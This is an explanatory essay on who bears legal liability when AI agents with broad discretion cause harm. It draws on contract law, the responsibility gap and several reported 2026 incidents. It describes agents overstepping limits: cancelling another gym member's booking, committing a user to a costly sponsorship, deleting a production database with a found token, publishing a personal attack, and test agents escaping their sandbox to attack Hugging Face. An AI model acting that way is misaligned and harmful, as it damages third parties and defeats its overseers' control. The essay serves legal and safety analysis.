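# Who bears the risk when an AI agent is given broad discretion to achieve an outcome

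## The argument that broad discretion moves risk to the provider

The law firm Pillsbury, in a primer for businesses that buy AI agents, argued that giving an agent broad discretion moves legal and financial risk from the customer to the supplier. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools that change things outside the conversation, such as a booking system, a bank account or a company's files. An agent has broad discretion when the customer specifies only the outcome and lets the agent choose the steps. If one of those steps harms somebody, the loss could fall on the customer, the company that supplied the agent, the company that trained the model inside it, or the victim.

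A minor incident at an Australian gym raises most of the difficulties. In 2026 a man whom ABC News called Andrew asked his agent to book him into popular morning classes. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent found the booking software accepted reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that it had already cancelled the first person's booking, as a test, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to reverse the change, but it could not. The gym's software blocked attempts to book a class or join a waitlist in another member's name, but it did not check for this on cancellations. The displaced member would have had to rejoin at the back.

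The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April 2026 and names the user as Andrew Bird, who had described it himself in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* noted considerable public scepticism for that reason. The story rests mostly on his account and on the agent's messages to him. The order of events is also uncertain, because The Next Web, following the ABC, puts the first cancellation before Andrew's question about the waitlist, while Information Age puts it after. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature of the software could do. The order affects how much blame Andrew bears, since he came close to inviting the shortcut if his question came first,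 but had asked for nothing of the kind if the cancellation did.

### Goal, means and permissions

A customer can give an agent three separate things: a goal, discretion over how to achieve it, and permissions. Permissions are the accounts, data, money and tools that the agent can technically reach, whatever its instructions.

Andrew's goal, a place in a gym class, was narrow, but he gave the agent broad discretion by not saying how it should get him in. Graham Barlow, a TechRadar writer quoted by The Next Web, now ends every agent prompt with a line telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. That line would have narrowed the means without changing Andrew's goal. A user could also set a broad goal, such as staying fit all year, but insist on approving every booking.

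Permissions also vary independently of the agent's goal and freedom. One missing check let Andrew's agent reach other members' bookings, which neither he nor, presumably, the gym meant to allow. With that check in place, an agent with the same goal and freedom would have received an error message, and nobody would have lost a place. Barlow's extra line, by contrast, leaves the cancel command available and relies on the agent to follow the instruction.

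Bird treated access and discretion as one thing when he wrote that the permission he gave had brought him both "power" and "blast radius", meaning the reach of any damage. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, distinguished them in its comment on the case, advising individuals against giving agents broad access or broad decision-making authority. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) observed that across dozens of recent AI breaches humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means, so discretion is clearly part of the problem. But the size of the possible loss depends heavily on permissions, and whoever controls those may not be the person who granted the discretion. In the gym case, whoever wrote the booking software largely controlled them.

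### The chain of actors

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out that several companies and the user can share responsibility for one agent's act. The gym case is a slightly awkward example because nobody sold Andrew a finished agent. He used OpenClaw, which Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and was created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Andrew connected it to Claude, a model from Anthropic, which has no part in OpenClaw.

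Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to study the subject, and its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions. In the group's hypothetical case, the seller is Company Y, which offers the public a personal assistant that can operate a computer. A customer, Alice, tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight and to ask her before any high-impact action. The agent needs her details from a document on the servers of a cloud company, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it should consult Alice, that she is asleep and that the class may soon be full. It then hacks into Z's servers, causes further downtime and exposes other people's personal data, which criminals use for identity theft.

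| Actor | Gym case | Singapore hypothetical | What the actor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | Anthropic | The maker of the model inside Y's assistant | Training, safety testing, the model's general tendencies |
| Provider: supplies the working agent | No commercial seller; Steinberger created the free software | Company Y | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, access limits, approval features |
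| Deployer: an organisation using an agent in its own business | None | None | Permissions inside the business, choice of tasks, oversight |
| User: gives the agent its task | Andrew | Alice | The request, its limits, monitoring |
| Third party: suffers harm without any contract with those who built or used the agent | The member who lost a place | The people whose data leaked | Almost nothing |

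One company can fill several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent directly to consumers. IMDA's longer list has nine kinds of actor, including the makers of the tools that agents call. The agent is not on the list of possible defendants because in most jurisdictions only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. If no person or company has to pay, the victim bears the loss.

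### Risk under a contract and liability to outsiders

"Moving risk to the provider" can describe two changes. The first is between the parties to a contract. Company Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does. A business customer with more bargaining power might obtain the reverse, such as an indemnity, in which the provider promises to cover the customer's losses or its liability to others.

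The other change concerns outsiders. People whose data leaked from Z's servers never agreed to Y's terms, and under the rule of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only its parties and only they can enforce it. Y's terms therefore cannot take away the victims' claims, although IMDA's group noted that disclaimers may affect whether a company owed outsiders a duty of care. An indemnity doesn't remove those claims either. If a court holds a customer liable to an outsider, the customer owes the money even if the agent's broad discretion shifts the risk to the provider under their contract. The customer must then recover the money from the provider, which works only if the provider is solvent and the indemnity covers the event.

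Outsiders can rely on three main kinds of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, usually an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. In the gym case, a court hearing a negligence claim would examine what Andrew, Steinberger, Anthropic and the booking company each did to prevent the cancellation. Strict liability would make that inquiry unnecessary for whichever of them it covered. Vicarious liability fits least easily, because it requires a wrong by another person, and software is not a person in law.

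### The argument in brief

The argument for this shift starts with responsibility for ordinary machines, which the philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias describes in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Someone who uses a candle properly but burns down a house is responsible for the fire, whereas the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias attributes the difference to control. The operator knows from a manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, what the device will do in normal use, and can therefore control it. Responsibility passes from the maker to the operator along with that control.

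An agent with broad discretion comes with no comparable manual. Company Y can warn Alice that its assistant may do unexpected things, but it cannot list them, so she lacks the kind of control that a candle's owner has. On this argument, some of the risk should therefore move from whoever no longer chooses the means to whoever supplies the capacity to choose them. Pillsbury's primer reaches this conclusion partly by comparing the agent to a hired consultant.

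The provider's influence over the agent lends some support to the last step of the argument. Company Y selected the assistant's tools and wrote its built-in instructions, and customers cannot see some of that influence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue. A customer can hardly guard against a hidden preference, and the company that put it there has a weak case for making her bear the resulting loss.

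### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that the maker of a learning machine also loses control of it, so he did not conclude that responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In his account, it is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. He applied this test to a vehicle on Mars that learns as it drives. The vehicle stores a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to pick a route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was suitable, the code was correct, and the machine acquired the decisive records only after it landed.

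Matthias made the same point about a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it could not have predicted that particular wait. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors to improve, so a single error does not show that anyone built the system badly. Matthias called the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for a "responsibility gap". He wrote that society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he did not think that was realistic.

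The Pillsbury primer cites Matthias and still concludes that risk moves to the provider, but his argument supports only half of that conclusion. It gives a reason to relieve the user, and the provider can use the same reason as an excuse. When one person gives up control, nobody else in the chain necessarily gains it. Anthropic trained a general model and, as far as anyone has reported, knew nothing about this gym. Steinberger wrote software that connects a model to a user's accounts. Neither picked out the person in first place on the waitlist, and by his account neither did Andrew. When he left the steps to the agent, the choice went to a program that cannot owe anybody anything. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a developer, a deployer or a user can each point to the system's autonomy as a defence. If Andrew can defend himself by saying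 he didn't control the harmful step, there has to be a reason why the companies can't do the same.

There are such reasons, but they rest on the developer's control over testing, access and training rather than over that step. Unlike Matthias's lift, which rewrites part of its own program after delivery, the model inside a current agent usually stays fixed while customers use it, so its developer can test the same model on thousands of tasks before release. A developer that hosts its model can also restrict access later, as Anthropic did in April 2026, when it cut off Claude subscribers' use of OpenClaw over the cost of running it. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse to do what Andrew's agent did. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, training affects how often this kind of harm occurs, even though no engineer can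 predict the next instance.

Matthias allowed, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He set this aside as a different point, but it may be the main one for a court, since testing, selling and warning are all human decisions. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) accordingly criticises scholars who infer from AI's unpredictability that existing liability law is inadequate. Matthias also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper. The law can separate them, because under strict liability a company pays even if it deserves no blame. Matthias remained pessimistic, however, and told The Irish Times in 2023 that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution and was widening into an "abyss" (*This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*).

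IMDA's group considered what would follow if everyone in its hypothetical had taken reasonable care. The hack could still have happened, and the result would be a residual loss, which is harm that occurs even though nobody was careless. Alice's lack of control does not by itself explain why Company Y should pay for that loss. Making the company pay requires some further ground, such as a promise in the contract, a rule that treats the agent's acts as the company's own, a failure in design or testing, the provider's ability to prevent such harm more cheaply than anyone else, or a statute that assigns the loss to the provider. The case for moving risk to the provider depends on whether any of these grounds holds, and for how much of the loss.

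## Four incidents in which the agent chose the harmful step

In the gym case, one person lost a place on a waitlist. Four other incidents in 2026 did more damage, and in each an agent took a harmful step that nobody had asked it to take. In two of them, the agent used access that a person had deliberately given it. In another, the agent found a powerful credential that its user had left accessible, and in the remaining one, a group of agents broke in.

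### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman runs a very small technology company in San Francisco. One evening in January he asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual Davos conference for politicians and company heads, and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a slot, or at least a coffee. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland it succeeded, but Heyneman woke to find that it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and when he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

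The headline advises readers not to give agents a credit card, but this agent apparently did its damage just by sending messages on Heyneman's behalf. A promise in a text message can start a dispute over a debt, so requiring Heyneman's approval before each message went out would have helped, while a spending limit on a card would have made no difference. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the agent, similarly recommended letting a bot draft any number of emails but stopping it from sending them until its user has checked them. Lee did not say who should have set that up for Heyneman. If Shortwave's product offered an approval step and Heyneman switched it off, he looks more responsible than if the product sent messages without approval by default.

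Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the case as a typical one in which the user decides what the agent should achieve and the agent decides how. Yao argues that a general request for a speaking slot or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The company that built or deployed the agent may therefore be liable if the agent could accept payment terms without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he shares the fault.

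The Times wrote that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions, whereas Yao wrote that it went beyond them. The difference matters because breaking an explicit ban on spending would be a plainer failure of the product than misjudging an unstated limit. The organisers did not need to know whether the agent had legal authority to bind Heyneman, because they could refuse him entry. So far the user has borne the loss, although he did get into the event for his €4,000.

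### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held the live data those companies used to run their businesses. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software for trying out changes before customers see them. When it hit a mismatched login credential, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another,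 and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its job. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the ordinary backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

PocketOS had not meant to give the agent this power. Crane wrote that he had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data. He complained that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed that this token had the widest access Railway offers, but listed narrower kinds that reach only one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might not have saved the database,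 because if PocketOS needed it to manage domains for its live service, it may still have had to reach the environment that held the live data. Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one for managing domains could not delete a volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of its safety rules, which was never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked (git tracks versions of code). Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what happened, though its purpose was clear. The agent also wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. This statement, which newspapers called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* pointed out that such systems generate text from patterns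 in their training data and the current conversation. Crane concluded that written instructions are advisory and that the systems an agent calls must enforce the rules.

At least three companies could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent would not find it and stored a backup elsewhere, since Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Cursor could have blocked the command. Its documentation, as quoted by Crane, advertised guardrails against actions that destroy production environments. Railway could have delayed the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to programs within days, which suggests that the precaution was easy to add, and Tom's Hardware read the company's post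 as admitting some culpability. Closer human supervision would probably not have helped, because nobody can reliably notice and stop a deletion in nine seconds. The accountancy body ICAEW wrote that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing, though his own post does not mention this.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. At first he could restore only a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the rest from separate disaster backups, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Crane confirmed the quick recovery on Sunday. By his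 own account, Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, but the rental companies still spent Saturday without the missing records.

The lasting loss was therefore mostly a weekend of disruption and labour, borne by PocketOS, the rental companies and the drivers at their counters. Crane contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway, leaving Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that somebody had given a fully permissioned token, implying that PocketOS was responsible for the agent. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either.

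### The attack on a software maintainer

Maintainers of open-source software decide which outside contributions to accept. In February a maintainer named Shambaugh rejected code from an autonomous agent. Shambaugh reported that the agent responded by writing and publishing a personal attack. According to Yao, the agent ran on a setup like OpenClaw, the free software in the gym case. Its operator had reportedly given it broad autonomy to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and blog about its work. The operator used minimal prompts and did not read the attack before the agent published it.

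At PocketOS, a token that could only manage domains would have prevented the harm and still let the agent do its job. In this case, the harmful act was a blog post, and the operator had deliberately given the agent all the access it needed, including permission to write blog posts. The operator could have required approval for each post, but that would have removed much of the convenience of an agent that works unattended. Requiring approval only for posts about named people might have been enough.

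Yao divides the incident into three stages. The operator first set a lawful, open-ended goal. The agent then turned criticism of its code into an attack on a person, which no instruction called for, and finally published the result without confirmation. Yao thinks the operator's risk of liability grows with the freedom they knowingly gave the agent, and grows further if they ignored signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on whoever developed or deployed the system, if it allowed an agent to publish damaging claims without review. That helps a victim less when the software is free, because there may be no company behind it with money or insurance.

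The evidence is thinner than for the other incidents. Yao relies on the maintainer's report and describes the attack as alleged. An operator who wanted to insult somebody could instruct an agent to do it and then blame the agent's autonomy. Yao suggests that a court would look at the operator's prompts, the configuration files, the drafts and the publication times. Those records would be the best way to rule out such an instruction. So far the maintainer has borne the harm, despite having no contract with the operator and no say over what the agent could do.

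### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models when agents running on them left their isolated environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July and acknowledged that its agents had used stolen credentials.

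OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks, built the test environment and was responsible for monitoring. It had not given the agents access to Hugging Face, but it controlled every safeguard on its own side that might have kept them out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, which had to deal with the intrusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California says some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

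The attack prompted several bills on liability. It also led a coalition of 15 states to demand transparency from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack, subpoenaed the company in September and sued it on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

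#### California's claims

Bonta makes two claims against OpenAI. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that the company misled its users and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. He alleges that OpenAI's testing puts any computer connected to the internet at risk. Both claims concern what OpenAI itself said and did, so neither requires the court to decide whether an agent resembles an employee, a contractor or a product.

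Bonta rejects the picture of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. He also alleges that it deliberately removed safeguards from the versions it tested, ran them in a test environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. His argument requires only that this general kind of event was predictable, not that OpenAI could have named Hugging Face as the target. How specific the prediction must be is a separate question of negligence law. Matthias's programmer could point to a suitable method and correct code, but OpenAI cannot say the same of its test environment if Bonta's allegations are true.

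According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is weaker evidence that the July attack was foreseeable than it seems. Bonta writes that OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI could not have learned from cases it did not know about in July. Those cases are more relevant to whether the danger continues and whether the monitoring was good enough to detect it. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted documents, so the full list of incidents remains unknown.

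In the complaint, Bonta argues that people and organisations that rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The remedies he seeks would only partly achieve this. Stanciuc reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. These would make the testing more expensive for OpenAI and perhaps safer for everyone else. But they don't include damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the attack.

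#### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

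The first of these points could hurt OpenAI as much as help it. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But a court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care may look at what its competitors were doing, and OpenAI might then benefit from not being the only lab with the problem. The improvements since July could persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary, but they don't rebut the allegations about what OpenAI knew beforehand.

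The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. He wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The state has not yet proved these accusations.

### Who chose the permissions

| Incident | Who set the task | How the agent got the access it used | Who could have stopped the step | Who has borne the loss so far |
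|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos | Heyneman, the user | He let it send messages | Heyneman, Shortwave | Heyneman |
| PocketOS | PocketOS, the deployer | It found a token in an unrelated file | PocketOS, Cursor, Railway | PocketOS, the rental companies, their drivers |
| Software maintainer | The agent's operator | The operator let it publish a blog | The operator, whoever designed the setup | The maintainer |
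| Hugging Face | OpenAI, the model developer | It broke in | OpenAI | Hugging Face and other organisations |

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case for making an AI company pay, but we can learn little from it about whether giving an agent discretion moves risk from the customer to the provider. OpenAI's test involved no customer who could share the blame and no contract that could shift the risk.

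In the other three incidents a user or deployer had chosen the permissions, and a provider can point to that choice in its defence, though the defence is stronger in some cases than in others. The operator of the agent that attacked the maintainer knew that it could publish without review. Heyneman presumably knew that his agent could send messages, but he may not have realised that it would agree to a price. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and Railway has acknowledged that its own design made the mistake easy. It would be odd to say that PocketOS accepted a risk that its supplier had failed to make visible.

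The PocketOS incident also complicates the idea that broad discretion causes the harm. PocketOS had given its agent a routine task and written safety rules, a much narrower assignment than getting a user into Davos, yet it suffered the larger disruption. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observed that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. A customer who limits an agent's discretion only through written rules may still be exposed to any harm the agent's permissions allow.

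Brinsa was responding to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who objects to describing agents as if they made choices of their own. Ferguson said in September that when companies had claimed an AI system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. PocketOS is an exception, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything. But Ferguson's wider point still holds, since people supplied the model, the token and the route by which the order reached Railway. Saying that the agent chose the step identifies where the sequence went wrong, but not which of those people should pay.

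No one has reported that a model developer or provider compensated the victims in any of the four incidents. Railway, which hosted the database but did not supply the agent, came closest by recovering the data.

### What four incidents cannot show about frequency

These cases became public partly because they were dramatic. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, helped by an apology that included swearing. An agent that books the right flight or wastes £40 attracts no attention. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that the event happened and why it counts as an incident. Counting such entries would give the number of known failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of tasks that agents carried out.

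The longer lists have the same gap. Crane cited several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and watched the agent run more commands. He was collecting failures to support his case and did not say how many sessions passed without one. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control is given without the total number of test runs. It also comes from experimental models with some safeguards removed, so it would be a poor guide to the products customers buy even if the total were known.

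Some harm also goes unnoticed or unreported, so the true number of cases would be higher than the public one. OpenAI learned of an attack by hundreds of its own agents only when Hugging Face told it. A small business that loses a few hours to an agent's mistake has little reason to announce it, and a person who loses a place on a waitlist may never learn that an agent was involved.

Kyle Wild, a software engineer who told the Times that he lets agents pay his parking tickets and text his friends, pointed out that human employees also make mistakes. To show that agents with broad discretion are unusually risky, someone would have to compare them with people doing the same work and with agents that must follow prescribed steps or ask for approval. The four incidents include neither comparison. They show that an agent can turn an ordinary request into a serious loss, but an insurer could not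 use them to set a premium.

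## How service contracts divide risk between client and contractor

The most direct reason for a provider to pay for its agent's mistakes is that it promised to. Businesses have long negotiated such promises with human contractors. Pillsbury's primer draws on that experience by comparing AI to a consultant, whom a client can hire in three ways.

When a consultant writes a report, the client decides what to do with it, so the consultant answers for the quality of the advice and the client takes most of the risk of acting on it. In staff augmentation, the consultant instead supplies people who join the client's team and work under its close instruction. The client chooses the steps and bears the consequences if they are wrong. In a managed service, the client specifies an outcome, such as a correct payroll every month, and the consultant chooses how to deliver it.

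In a managed service, risk moves to the consultant because the client does not choose the staff, software or checks. The client therefore cannot correct a bad choice, and may not learn of one until the payroll is wrong. The consultant can correct bad choices and can charge for the risk that it fails to do so.

Each arrangement has a counterpart in AI. A chatbot that drafts a market analysis for someone to read is like the consultant who writes a report. An assistant that edits a spreadsheet or sends an email as instructed is like the augmented staff. An agent with broad discretion is like the managed service because the customer specifies only the outcome, and Pillsbury concludes that here too the risk should move to the provider.

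Companies usually buy AI as software as a service (SaaS), which means they rent access to a hosted program and are responsible for how they use it. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that this suits a tool that only makes suggestions, but argues that a provider whose product acts for the customer is closer to supplying a service than renting out software. It also places agents on a spectrum, from general platforms on which customers build and direct their own agents to ready-made agents that customers can barely adjust and that perform a particular function, such as answering suppliers' questions about payments.

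Pillsbury's comparison fits ready-made agents much better than agents that companies build themselves on a general platform. A company could give an agent it built only an outcome to achieve, which would leave the agent broad discretion, but the platform's owner would have had little control over how the agent worked.

### Promises of skill and promises of result

Contract law distinguishes between a promise to work with reasonable skill and a promise to achieve a result. Service contracts usually default to reasonable skill. Under the UK's *Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982*, a supplier acting in the course of a business implicitly promises reasonable care and skill. An accountant who meets that standard but misses a fraud has not broken the contract, unless they promised to find every fraud.

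UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental body that publishes model principles for international contracts, uses two distributors to illustrate the difference between promising a result and promising best efforts. One promises 15,000 sales within a year, sells 13,000 and has plainly failed to perform. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, and must do only what a reasonable firm of its kind would do in the same circumstances, such as advertising and visiting customers. A court expects more from a specialist chosen for its expertise, but even a specialist that promises best efforts does not guarantee the result. One contract can contain both kinds of promise.

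When the wording is unclear, UNIDROIT lists four factors for deciding which promise the supplier made: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. A later edition, UNIDROIT (2016), kept all four. The last factor supports Pillsbury's argument. In UNIDROIT's example, a company that teaches a client's engineers to use a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, because that depends partly on which engineers the client sends and whether they pay attention. A supplier that chooses the method on its own has no such excuse, so a court will more readily hold it to the result.

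The degree of risk in a task often weighs against treating an AI agent's result as guaranteed. UNIDROIT contrasts a delivery of 20 tons of steel, which a seller can be expected to guarantee, with a satellite launch by an agency whose past launches failed 22 per cent of the time, which the agency can't be expected to guarantee. An agent with an uncertain record on a difficult task looks more like the satellite launch. Customers want a guarantee because the agent is unpredictable, but that also makes a court less likely to find one that the contract doesn't state.

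American construction law gives discretion a more explicit role. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a builder who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them. Courts do not extend this protection to a performance specification, which sets the result and leaves the method to the builder. In the Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), a builder with a $21.4 million contract for an Army Reserve centre in Maryland planned one central stormwater system, then discovered that the state required many small ones and asked the Army for another $1.8 million. The court called the builder's discretion a key factor in distinguishing the two kinds of specification. Because the builder had been free to design the system to suit local rules, it bore the extra cost and had to return $418,406 that the Army had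 already paid.

A single job can contain both kinds of specification. In the Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), a government drawing required the builder to match existing foundations, which were 18 inches thick, but the new building needed between 43 and 53 inches. The court held that the government had implicitly warranted the thickness it dictated. The government had specified only the required performance for the ventilation, so the builder bore the risk that suitable generators would not fit in the space. A court could divide an agent's work the same way, leaving the customer responsible for a step it dictated and the provider responsible for the steps the customer left open.

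These two decisions, neither of which binds later courts, support Pillsbury less than they seem to. Both builders had already promised a finished building, and the dispute was about who paid for difficulties along the way. The builders' discretion helped determine who bore the cost of keeping that promise, but it did not create the promise. A provider that has agreed only to keep its software available has not made a comparable promise to deliver a result.

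English law can also hold a contractor to a result when the client restricts its choice of method. In the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), the energy company E.ON required its contractor to design foundations for offshore wind turbines in line with an international standard. A figure in that standard was wrong by a factor of about ten, and the foundations began to fail soon after completion. The contractor had to pay €26.25 million for repairs because it had also agreed that the design would ensure a lifetime of twenty years. The court noted that the standard set only minimum requirements and that the contractor was responsible for identifying where the work had to exceed them. A provider that guarantees an outcome may likewise be liable even if the customer specified some of the steps.

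Calling a specification a "performance specification" will probably not protect an owner who has in practice dictated the design, according to a legal digest from the National Academies Press. A company that tells its provider "you choose the method" and then supplies a forty-page procedure for the agent to follow has the same problem.

### Clauses for an agent bought as a service

Most companies that buy an agent today get no promise of a result. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (March 2026) observed that vendors still sell agents on SaaS terms with little or no change, so they typically promise only that the software will be available. GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA*, which introduces a free contract template for companies that build agents, recommends defining the agent as a tool and leaving the customer fully responsible for business decisions. Clifford Chance's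 *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) points out that many technology contracts also cap the supplier's liability at the fees and exclude the losses an agent is likely to cause.

Mayer Brown proposes instead borrowing from business process outsourcing contracts, in which a company pays a supplier to run a function such as customer support with the supplier's own staff. The main clauses have quite different effects when an agent takes an unauthorised step.

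**Delegation of authority.** This clause lists what the agent may and may not do. In Mayer Brown's example, it may offer a customer a technician visit but may not offer a refund or accept liability for a claim. The parties add rules on when the agent must stop and ask a person. Vorys' *Agentic AI* suggests sorting actions into four levels: actions the agent may take alone, may only recommend, may take only with human approval, and may neither recommend nor take. It also suggests monetary limits and a ban on accepting other companies' online terms on the customer's behalf. A monetary limit would have made the Davos sponsorship a clear breach.

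Without such a list, the parties may disagree about whether a step was unauthorised. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* raises the question of who is responsible when an agent stays within its technical permissions but goes beyond what the customer intended, and recommends defining the expected behaviour in advance. Customers who give an agent broad discretion need that definition most, but they will also find it hardest to write. If a company tells an agent to do whatever is necessary to reduce its supplier costs, very few steps are clearly outside the delegation. Broad discretion therefore strengthens the case for a promise of result, but weakens any claim that depends on showing that the agent exceeded its authority.

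Vorys offers a sample promise that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its limits. A customer would do better to leave out "knowingly", because a provider could argue that an agent that guessed did not knowingly exceed them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote afterwards that it had guessed instead of checking.

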